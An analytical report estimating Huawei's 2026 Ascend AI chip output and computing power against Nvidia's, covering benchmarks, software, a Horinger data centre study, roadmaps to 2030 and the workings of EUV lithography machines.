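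The 910C estimate in the table, 280,000 chips, is smaller but sensitive to its assumptions. It depends on how much foreign HBM was left after Huawei had used most of its stock, so a small error in the estimate of the original stock makes a large difference to the remainder. Lowering either Huawei's share of the stock or the packaging yield from 80% to 70% reduces the estimate by 130,000 chips, and lowering both reduces it to 36,000. Raising either to 90% adds 130,000.

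Based on IDC's figure for the first half of 2026, Huawei would need to ship 928,000 chips in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, because subtracting first-half shipments from the 2025 total leaves up to 512,000 for that year's second half, an increase of up to 71%. In 2026, though, most of the growth would have to come from the two versions of the 950, and Huawei's statements suggest that both were still scarce in the autumn. A total between 1 and 1.5 million fits this evidence better than a full 1.5 million. IDC's figures may understate output, because they exclude chips shipped abroad and any that Huawei has made but not yet delivered.

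SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 has held up less well than its figure for 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 already equal 71% of its 2025 total, so output would fall only if the second half were less than half as large as the first. They assumed that the foreign memory would have run out by then, and did not allow for large numbers of chips with slower memory. Smuggled memory may also explain part of the difference, and to that extent the forecast would not be wrong, because it applied only without smuggling.

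### Whether Huawei still makes the 910C

Huawei very probably kept making the 910C for much of 2026, since that was the obvious use for its remaining HBM2E. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources called the 910 series Huawei's cash cow and expected 910C production to double in 2026.

The slow arrival of the 950 also points to continued production. On 17 September 2026, Huawei said that systems built with the 950 were already in commercial use at scale. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports a more cautious account from Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. He said the 950PR was on the market but not yet in large volumes. The 950DT's SuperPoD, a system that links many chips to work as one, was still in testing, and Xu expected supply at scale at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

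Most of the 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 were therefore probably older models. Assuming 100,000 were 950PRs, the other 472,000 already exceed Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 910Cs for the whole year. Huawei may have been delivering 910Cs that it packaged in 2025, or selling 910Bs as well. It may also have had more memory than Epoch AI assumes, in which case Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C is too low.

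No public source confirms that Huawei was still packaging 910Cs in December 2026. Huawei will have little reason to continue once its stocks of foreign memory and dies run out, because a 950DT needs smaller logic dies and half as many HBM stacks.

The sources differ more about when Huawei made its 910Cs than about how many it will have made in total:

| Source | To the end of 2025 | 2026 | Total |
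|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 300,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 653,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 903,000–953,000 |
| Epoch AI | 610,000 | 430,000 | 1,040,000 |

The first two rows omit any 910Cs from 2024, when most Ascends were 910Bs. The similarity of the totals offers some reassurance, but not much, because SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI start from the same estimate of China's HBM stock, and Bloomberg's numbers are Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis's row also depends on Chinese HBM going into 910Cs in 2026, whereas Epoch AI assigns that memory to the 950DT. Adding the lowest figures for each period gives 550,000, and adding the highest gives 1.25 million. The best estimate is about one million, give or take several hundred thousand.

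Huawei has published one number that sets a lower limit. In September 2026 the company said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs built with the 910C, 虎嗅网 reports. If each was a full CloudMatrix384, they contain at least 384,000 chips. Smaller configurations would lower that number, and 910Cs in ordinary servers would add to it. The figure is well below all three totals in the table, so it can't show which is right. But if Huawei was counting full systems, a total of only 200,000 or 300,000 is hard to believe.

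### Huawei's claims about demand and Nvidia

At its annual conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei admitted that the supply of Ascends couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Xu repeated the point later that month. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei was supplying a limited number of customers abroad but had no plans to expand further, because it lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand.

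Other evidence supports Huawei's claim of strong demand, which a company might exaggerate. The quoted price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight component supplies. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

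Competitors have met some of the demand that Huawei couldn't. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei's difficulty in packaging two dies together had helped create a shortage, which let Cambricon win customers. TechNode reported that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, told reporters on 29 September that China's advanced chip capacity, which Ascends and smartphones share, couldn't meet fast-growing demand. Huawei could still make enough chips for its current phone business. Yu's account suggests that production of logic chips was limited, as well as the supply of memory.

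Xu also claimed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but said that Nvidia's market share there was hard to measure and that the comparison used the data available to Huawei. Huawei did not release the market shares or the method behind them. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 contradicts the claim, with Nvidia ahead by 678,000 chips to 572,000.

The two could both be right if Xu meant a later period. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* gives IDC's figure for Nvidia's 2025 shipments in China as around 2.2 million. Since Nvidia's first-half shipments fell by 44% between 2025 and 2026, it's possible to work out approximate figures for each half-year:

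| Chips shipped in China | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.21 million | About 0.99 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | More than 300,000 | Up to 512,000 | 572,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell by almost a third between the last two periods. Another fall of that size would bring them to about 460,000 in the second half of 2026, putting Huawei ahead even if its own shipments stopped growing. Huawei could well have been ahead by the time Xu spoke. This compares only the number of chips, and an average Nvidia chip may do much more computation than an average Ascend.

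The answer may also depend on which Nvidia chips one counts. Since February 2026, the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell small numbers of H200 chips to some Chinese customers. Nvidia said these sales brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, that is fewer than 45,000 chips. Licensed H200s can therefore hardly make up most of the 678,000 chips in IDC's count, unless Nvidia sold far more of them earlier in the year. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC didn't specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether it included the advanced B200 and B300. If Huawei compared Ascend only with Nvidia's licensed sales, it would already have been far ahead in the first half of the year.

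## How much computing power the output adds up to

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 910C differ in speed, and some Nvidia chips are several times as fast as either, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e) before adding them up. A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On this measure, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

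### From chips to H100-equivalents

Analysts usually compare chips on 8-bit numbers, as in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 H100e. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 trillion. Huawei's test results imply a 16-bit speed of about 750 trillion, or 0.76 H100e. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, credit a system of 384 chips with 300,000 trillion, which works out at 0.79 H100e per chip. The higher value reproduces Epoch AI's total:

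| Chip | Units in 2026 | Arithmetic per chip (H100 = 1) | Total H100e | Bandwidth per chip (H100 = 1) | Total bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 | 0.96 | 411,000 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 0.48 | 358,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 | 1.19 | 382,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 | 0.77 | 1,151,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so its total is 26 times as large. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. The percentage could easily be lower, because 1.5 million units looks high given Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year. One million Ascends in the same mix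 would provide 590,000 H100e, or 2.6% of Nvidia's output.

The 950 has less computing power than the older 910C because its dies are smaller. As Huawei switches to it, total computing power grows more slowly than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, about 610,000 of them 910Cs. If the others were half as fast as a 910C, that year's output came to about 560,000 H100e. In 2026, the number of chips rose by 88%, but computing power rose by only 58%.

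The 950 can also use 4-bit numbers, which the 910C doesn't support, and this doubles its speed to 2,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's B300 gains even more from the change, going from about five times as fast as a 950 at 8 bits to 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits.

Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text. The table's last column adds up to the bandwidth of 1.15 million H100s, at 3.35 terabytes per second each. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20.5 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's share rises to 5.6% of Nvidia's total and the gap shrinks from 26 times to 18. Epoch AI puts Huawei's bandwidth at 1.4% of Nvidia's, but that covers only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Those chips provide about 0.5% of Nvidia's total on arithmetic.

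Both measures are peak figures that leave out memory capacity, the links between chips, and software. Software alone can change a chip's throughput several-fold. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which an Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user.

### The CloudMatrix 384

Links between chips matter because large models don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte per weight is more than five 910Cs can hold. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each main layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. In each of these layers, the chips that hold those eight experts have to receive the token's data and return their results.

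Huawei compensates for slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 has 12 racks of 910Cs and four racks of switches, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips in one rack. The CloudMatrix network is non-blocking, which means every chip can send data at full speed even when all the others are sending. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

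The system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues say the network is entirely optical, but Epoch AI says copper connects the chips within each rack. Each 910C can send 0.4 terabytes per second over the network, compared with 0.9 for an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

A CloudMatrix 384 has 3.6 times the memory of a GB200 NVL72, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and roughly 1.6 times the arithmetic speed. It also draws 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 of these systems draw about 23 megawatts, or about 550 kilowatts each. Patel and colleagues doubt that the higher power use holds China back much. The country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid, and they see silicon as the scarcer resource.

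The best published measurements come from Huawei itself. Its engineers, with staff from the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate text. They took the Nvidia results for comparison from DeepSeek and from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving AI models, rather than testing Nvidia chips themselves.

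| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing prompts, default setup | 5,655 | 6,288 (H100) | 0.90 |
| Processing prompts, with work spread perfectly over the experts | 6,688 | 7,417 (H100) | 0.90 |
| Generating text | 1,943 | 2,172 (H100) | 0.89 |
| Generating text, compared with DeepSeek's own service | 1,943 | 1,850 (H800) | 1.05 |

Huawei measured a speed of 5,655 tokens per second. The 6,688 it advertises is a projection for prompts that use all the experts equally, which real prompts never do.

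A chip with less than 0.8 of an H100's peak speed therefore did about 0.9 of an H100's work. This runs against the common assumption that Ascends fall further behind in use than their specifications suggest. For text generation, the result is partly explained by the 910C having nearly the same memory bandwidth as an H100. The test also covered only one model, which Huawei had tuned its software to run, and other models may do worse.

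Throughput also falls quickly when users want faster answers. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second across 96 simultaneous requests when allowed up to 50 milliseconds per token. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it could handle only eight requests and generated 538 tokens per second.

### CANN and training on Ascend

Programmers use Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN has a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that schedules work and manages memory, and libraries of ready-made routines, called operators, for common calculations. An adapter connects it to PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write their models. When a new model needs a calculation that CANN handles slowly, a programmer has to write a faster operator by hand.

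Well-tuned routines reach about the same share of peak speed on the 910C as on Nvidia's chips. In Huawei's tests, 8-bit matrix multiplication ran at 77–83% of a 910C die's peak speed. DeepSeek's version of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, reached 65% on the 910C and 67% on an Nvidia H800.

Huawei's paper describes moving existing programs to CANN as "almost friction-free". But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

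Training a model is harder on a cluster than running it for users. If a chip fails while the model is running for users, only that chip's group is affected. During training, all the chips work on one calculation and exchange updates at every step, so a single slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

Other developers have since completed large training runs. Huawei reports training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, meaning that the model's own calculations used 30% of the chips' peak speed. In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan didn't name the chip but said that each had less memory than an H800's 80 GB, which rules out the 910C. Cunningham thinks the Ascend 910B, with 64 GB, is the most likely candidate.

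Meituan's claim holds up to a rough check. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per active weight per token. LongCat uses about 48 billion weights for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips took 33 days to train LongCat. Each chip would have to average about 70 trillion useful operations per second, a little under a fifth of the peak speed of one 910C die. A cluster with Pangu's 30% utilisation would reach that average even if it lost about 40% of its time to failures and restarts. LongCat scores well below the leading models in outside tests, but those tests measure the model's quality rather than whether the chips could complete its training.

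The evidence about DeepSeek's newer models is less clear. In April 2026 DeepSeek previewed V4, which it optimised for Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. That could mean the long first stage, when a model learns from trillions of tokens, or the shorter later stages, which consist largely of generating text and scoring it. The Straits Times reported in September that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained largely on Nvidia chips and used more Chinese ones to run the finished models.

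That division makes sense, because Nvidia's lead depends heavily on the task. Cunningham compares the GB300, a current Nvidia system built around the B300, with an Ascend 950DT, chip for chip:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | Specifications |
| Peak arithmetic, same number format | About 5 | Specifications |
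| Serving models | 2.9–3.3 | Cunningham's model |
| Training large models | 8–10 | Cunningham's model |

By the same estimates, a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, and a 910C uses roughly three times as much. The 950DT may therefore largely eliminate the CloudMatrix 384's power penalty for text generation.

### DeepSeek's live service on the Ascend 950

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascends, which is the best evidence of the chips' everyday use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic on Ascend 950s. During a two-hour period, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, after which each user received about 138 tokens per second.

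The wait is less remarkable than it looks, because most of the input had already been processed. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figure that 97.2% of it came from a cache. People who chat about a long document send it again with every question, and the system can reuse its earlier calculations. Only about 2,800 tokens of an average request were new. Each 950DT processes 26,030 new tokens per second at full load, so one chip could handle them in roughly 110 milliseconds. DeepSeek also gives a speed of 929,600 tokens per second, which is the same rate with cached tokens included.

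Caching doesn't explain the speed of the answers. At 138 tokens per second, a user gets a new token about every 7 milliseconds, half the time allowed by the strictest limit in Huawei's 2025 tests. V4.1 Flash and R1 are different models, so the improvement isn't all due to the chip. DeepSeek did not say how many 950DTs it was using or what share of its traffic they carried. The figures show that Ascends can run a popular commercial service at good speed, a higher standard than a benchmark, but they come from DeepSeek itself.

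### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Another way to estimate how much computing power Huawei has installed is to study single data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much computing equipment is below. Four buildings had enough cooling for a combined 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be operating, based partly on coloured traces that moving fan blades had left in the images.

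Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. The estimate also allows for a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the area, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It comes to 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which draw 170 megawatts and provide 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, Colossus 2 would hold about 1.1 million H100e, which is more computing power than all the Ascends Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Horinger is about the size of the world's largest site in August 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye think the sites in Ulanqab and Wuhu could match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it may not be the largest in China.

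Their sales data are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's production model. The data put sales at 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, whereas the model estimates production at 610,000 by the end of 2025 and only 430,000 more in all of 2026. The discrepancy matters little for Horinger, where cooling limits the number of chips, but it shows how uncertain the totals are.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. DeepSeek's planned data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, would add more than this expansion. Its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would provide about 81,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now.

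### The Ascend 960, 970 and larger systems

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation:

| Chip | Planned date | Peak 4-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth | SMIC process, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 2,000 | 4.0 TB/s | N+3 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 4,000 | 9.6 TB/s | N+3 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 8,000 | 14.4 TB/s | N+4, probably |
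| 980 | 2029 | 16,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | – | – |
| 990 | 2030 | – | – | First Ascend with stacked logic |

For an Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as a 950, with N+4 adding only 20% to density, other changes would have to make it 3.3 times as fast. Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies and more dies per package, so the roadmap depends on yields and on Huawei's packaging partners.

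Nvidia is also improving its chips. Its B300 already reaches 13,500 trillion operations per second, well above the target for Huawei's 970, and the newer Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, which is Rubin's speed divided by the 950's. If Huawei's 960DT arrives early that year as planned, Nvidia's newest chip would be just under nine times as fast as Huawei's.

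Larger systems are a more promising route for Huawei. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, and its successor will link 15,488. Networks this large can't be non-blocking. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, so data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but that figure doesn't measure how much gets through when every chip is busy. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other, would be more useful, but Huawei hasn't published it.

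Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network fairly well, because spreading the experts over many chips produces mostly tiny messages. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, quoted by The Straits Times, believes that larger systems and better packaging are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. Liao likewise argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that Huawei should be judged by its systems rather than its chips. The CloudMatrix results support this view for serving models, but there are no comparable results yet for a working SuperPoD of 8,192 chips.

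### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of logic on another, so that it can fit more transistors above each square millimetre even if SMIC can't print smaller ones. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031, using 5 nm-class transistors. Stacking also replaces some long wires across the chip with short vertical ones, so signals arrive sooner.

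The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps in an HBM stack can provide, so Huawei relies on hybrid bonding, which directly joins tiny copper pads on the two surfaces. Huawei started with part of its 2026 Kirin phone chip and reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed. It measured the power saving with the chip slowed down and the speed gain at full voltage, so a phone can't have both at once.

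Its density figures are also hard to compare with others. They start at 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025, while the SemiAnalysis teardown found 113 million for N+3, the process Huawei used that year.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. At the defect density worked out earlier for SMIC, 70% of phone dies work, so 49% of untested pairs would have two good dies. With 400 mm² dies like those in the Ascend 950, only 12% of pairs would. Testing dies first and stacking only good ones avoids most of this loss, but Huawei would then have to place each die individually with great precision. AI chips also give off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the lower layer has to lose its heat through the upper one or through the package beneath.

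Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, with the layers made on a 1.6 nm-class TSMC process. Feynman would have nearly four times the transistor density of the Ascends sold at the same time.

### Projections to 2030 and how far off they could be

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's 2028 output will equal just under 1 million H100s in computing power, about 1% of Nvidia's. That is about a million Ascend 960s. The projection assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, that CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis forecasts, and that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's supply. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power would be about 100 times Huawei's.

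Epoch AI's more generous case for 2030 assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a scenario rather than an estimate because the Ascend 980 has no published specifications.

There are good reasons to think the 2028 projection is too low. Chips with Chinese HBM make up only 16% of the Ascends in Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026, and the projection leaves out every other kind. Forecasts have also underestimated Huawei before, as the US government's did in 2025. A less cautious projection might change three things:

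- Huawei could also sell 750,000 chips with slower memory, as it planned to do in 2026. At the speed of an Ascend 960, they would add about 0.8 million H100e.
- CXMT could use half its DRAM wafers for HBM instead of a fifth, which would multiply the output of chips with HBM by 2.5.
- Huawei could pair twice as much logic with each gigabyte of HBM, which would double the computing power from the same memory.

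Together, these changes would raise the total to 5.8 million H100e, nearly six times Epoch AI's projection but only about 6% of Nvidia's total. Logic dies would become a serious limit. At the Ascend 950's speed and the 35% yield assumed earlier for its dies, making 5.8 million H100e would take about 38,000 SMIC wafers a month. That is nearly twice what all of China was producing in early 2026, if Nikkei's sources are right, but it is possible if SMIC reaches the 80,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027.

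The same calculation suggests that the 2030 scenario could be too high. Even with N+4's extra density, 12–18 million H100e would take roughly 65,000–100,000 wafers a month at that yield. Epoch AI assumes in its model that memory remains the limit, and acknowledges that its figures through 2028 are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

Better software could also make each Ascend more useful without changing its H100e value. Chinese developers have few alternatives, so they have a strong incentive to find and fix CANN's weaknesses. Huawei has released much of CANN's code, and the 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make programs written for Nvidia chips easier to adapt.

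China can still train a large model even though Huawei's output is a small share of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output is spread over many customers and one project needs only a fraction of it. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, took roughly twice as much computation to train as LongCat. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete its main training run in about 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five days. Those 50,000 Ascend chips are less than a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. But the main run may be a fifth or less of a project's total computation, so a developer would need the cluster for much of a year. Huawei's low output would therefore mainly limit how many such projects China can run at once.

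## How an EUV lithography machine works

EUV machines can print features as small as 13 nm in one exposure. SMIC has none, so it relies on multipatterning. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb almost a third of the light, so the light source has to be very powerful. ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters.

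### Making light from tin

Lamps and ordinary lasers can't produce enough light at 13.5 nm. ASML's machines instead produce it by using a laser to turn tin into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes the source that Fomenkov helped develop at ASML, which was used to make the first commercial EUV chips. Gas pressure pushes molten tin through a vibrating nozzle, and the jet breaks into droplets 27 micrometres across. They cross the chamber at 80 metres per second, and the laser hits 50,000 of them every second. A droplet moves its own width in a third of a microsecond, so the timing must be very precise.

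The laser fires at each droplet twice. A weak pulse spreads the tin into a disc about 400 micrometres wide, and then a much stronger one heats the disc to more than 200,000°C. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, this strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom. The ions emit light at many wavelengths, with a strong peak near 13.5 nm.

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. It depends on the density of the tin. A dense plasma reabsorbs much of its own light, while a thin one lets too much of the laser beam pass through. Flattening the droplet first helps, but Fomenkov puts the efficiency at 6%. A 250 W source needs 21.5 kilowatts of laser light on the droplets, or 430 millijoules per droplet. The carbon dioxide (CO₂) laser that supplies this light turns about 3% of its electricity into light. The laser's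 total power consumption approaches 1 megawatt, according to *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (2026).

### Collecting the light and keeping the mirror clean

A curved collector mirror catches part of the light and directs it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine. The quoted power of an EUV source is normally the power at this point.

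Fomenkov lists a collector reflectivity of 41% and a reserve of 10% for evening out the pulses. With 6% conversion efficiency, a 21.5-kilowatt laser should give 476 W of EUV light, but the source delivers 250 W. The rest probably misses the collector or is absorbed by gas on the way.

The collector mirror directly faces the exploding tin, and even a very thin film of tin dims it. At 50,000 droplets a second, the source uses about 300 grams of tin a day. ASML fills the chamber with hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas slows fast tin ions and carries tin vapour away from the collector. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that the pumps can remove.

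By 2019 a collector lasted more than 100 billion pulses, or only about 23 days of continuous operation at 50,000 pulses a second, and replacing it took 28 hours. Bits&Chips reports that current sources run for well over a year before needing a clean collector. A new manufacturer therefore has to show how long its source keeps working, as well as how bright it is.

### Mirrors smooth to the width of an atom

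After the intermediate focus, four mirrors that form the illuminator shape the beam and spread it over the mask. Two of them consist of many small facets, which Liddle, Zimmermann and colleagues (2017) call the field and pupil facet mirrors. By tilting facets, the machine can change the angles at which light reaches the mask without blocking any of it. Another six mirrors, the projection optics, carry the pattern from the mask to the wafer and shrink it fourfold.

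An ordinary polished surface reflects almost no EUV light when the beam hits it nearly head-on. EUV mirrors therefore have 40–50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair just under 7 nm thick. Every boundary reflects a little light, and because each pair is about half a wavelength thick, the reflections reinforce one another. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives a maximum reflectivity of about 70%. Reflectivity falls quickly at other wavelengths, or when light arrives more than about 11 degrees from the best angle.

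The surface also has to be extremely smooth. A standard approximation gives the share of reflected light that a slightly rough mirror scatters:

scattered share = (4π × roughness / wavelength)²

Mirror roughness of 0.2 nm, about the width of an atom, scatters 3.5% of EUV light at one mirror and 19% over six. The same roughness would scatter less than 0.02% of the 193 nm light in a DUV machine. Some of the scattered light lands on parts of the wafer that should stay dark, which reduces contrast. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (Shintake, 2024) compares this loss of contrast to fog.

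The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML, the market leader, and each mirror takes months to make. James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, cites ASML's 2025 annual report as saying that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build.

### The mask, the wafer and the resist

The mask is also a multilayer mirror, with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. Light hits it at 6 degrees from perpendicular so that the reflected beam doesn't return along the incoming one. At this angle, the raised pattern casts slight shadows, which designers have to correct for.

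A particle on the mask can print the same defect on every wafer. In 2019 ASML's target was less than one new particle per 10,000 wafers. Chipmakers can also stretch a thin protective film, called a pellicle, in front of the mask to catch particles where they are too far out of focus to print. But light passes through the film twice, and some is lost each time. ASML's 2018 pellicle transmitted 83% per pass, leaving 69% of the light after both. With the 88% version planned for 2020, 77% would remain.

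The machine exposes the wafer in rectangular fields, scanning the mask and wafer past a narrow strip of light. The mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because the optics shrink the image fourfold. Each new layer has to line up with the ones below. *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* (van Gerven) gives an alignment accuracy of 0.9 nm between machines for ASML's NXE:3800E. Warming a 300 mm wafer by 0.01°C makes it about 8 nm wider, so the machine has to control the temperature and correct for any remaining expansion.

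Finally, the light reaches the resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts of energy, 14 times as much as a photon from a DUV machine, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre. A square of 13 by 13 nm receives about 3,400 on average, and this number typically varies at random by 1.7%. The resist absorbs only some of these photons, so the percentage variation in the number absorbed is larger.

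A chip has billions of features, so a few will receive far too little light or far too much. Shintake puts the acceptable failure rate for electrical contacts in mass-produced logic below 3 in 100 billion. A higher dose of light makes failures rarer but slows the machine.

### How much light reaches the wafer

The light reflects 11 times after the intermediate focus: four times in the illuminator, once at the mask and six times in the projection optics. If each reflection keeps 70%, a simple calculation gives the exposure time:

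light reaching the wafer = 0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%

energy needed = π × (15 cm)² × 30 mJ/cm² ≈ 21 joules

exposure time = 21 joules / (2% × source power)

A 250 W source delivers about 5 W to the wafer and takes 4.3 seconds to expose it, while a 15 W source delivers 0.3 W and takes 71 seconds. Small differences in mirror reflectivity also have a large effect over 11 reflections. At 65% reflectivity, less than 0.9% of the light would reach the wafer instead of about 2%, and the source would need 2.3 times the power to compensate.

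Real exposures take longer, for several reasons:

- The mirrors reflect 70% only at their best wavelength and angle, and they get dirty.
- Pellicles and the thin gas inside the machine absorb more light, as does an optional membrane near the wafer.
- ASML's standard test covers the wafer with 96 fields. Some hang over the edge, so their total area is 17% larger than the wafer's.
- The machine also needs time to exchange wafers and move between fields.

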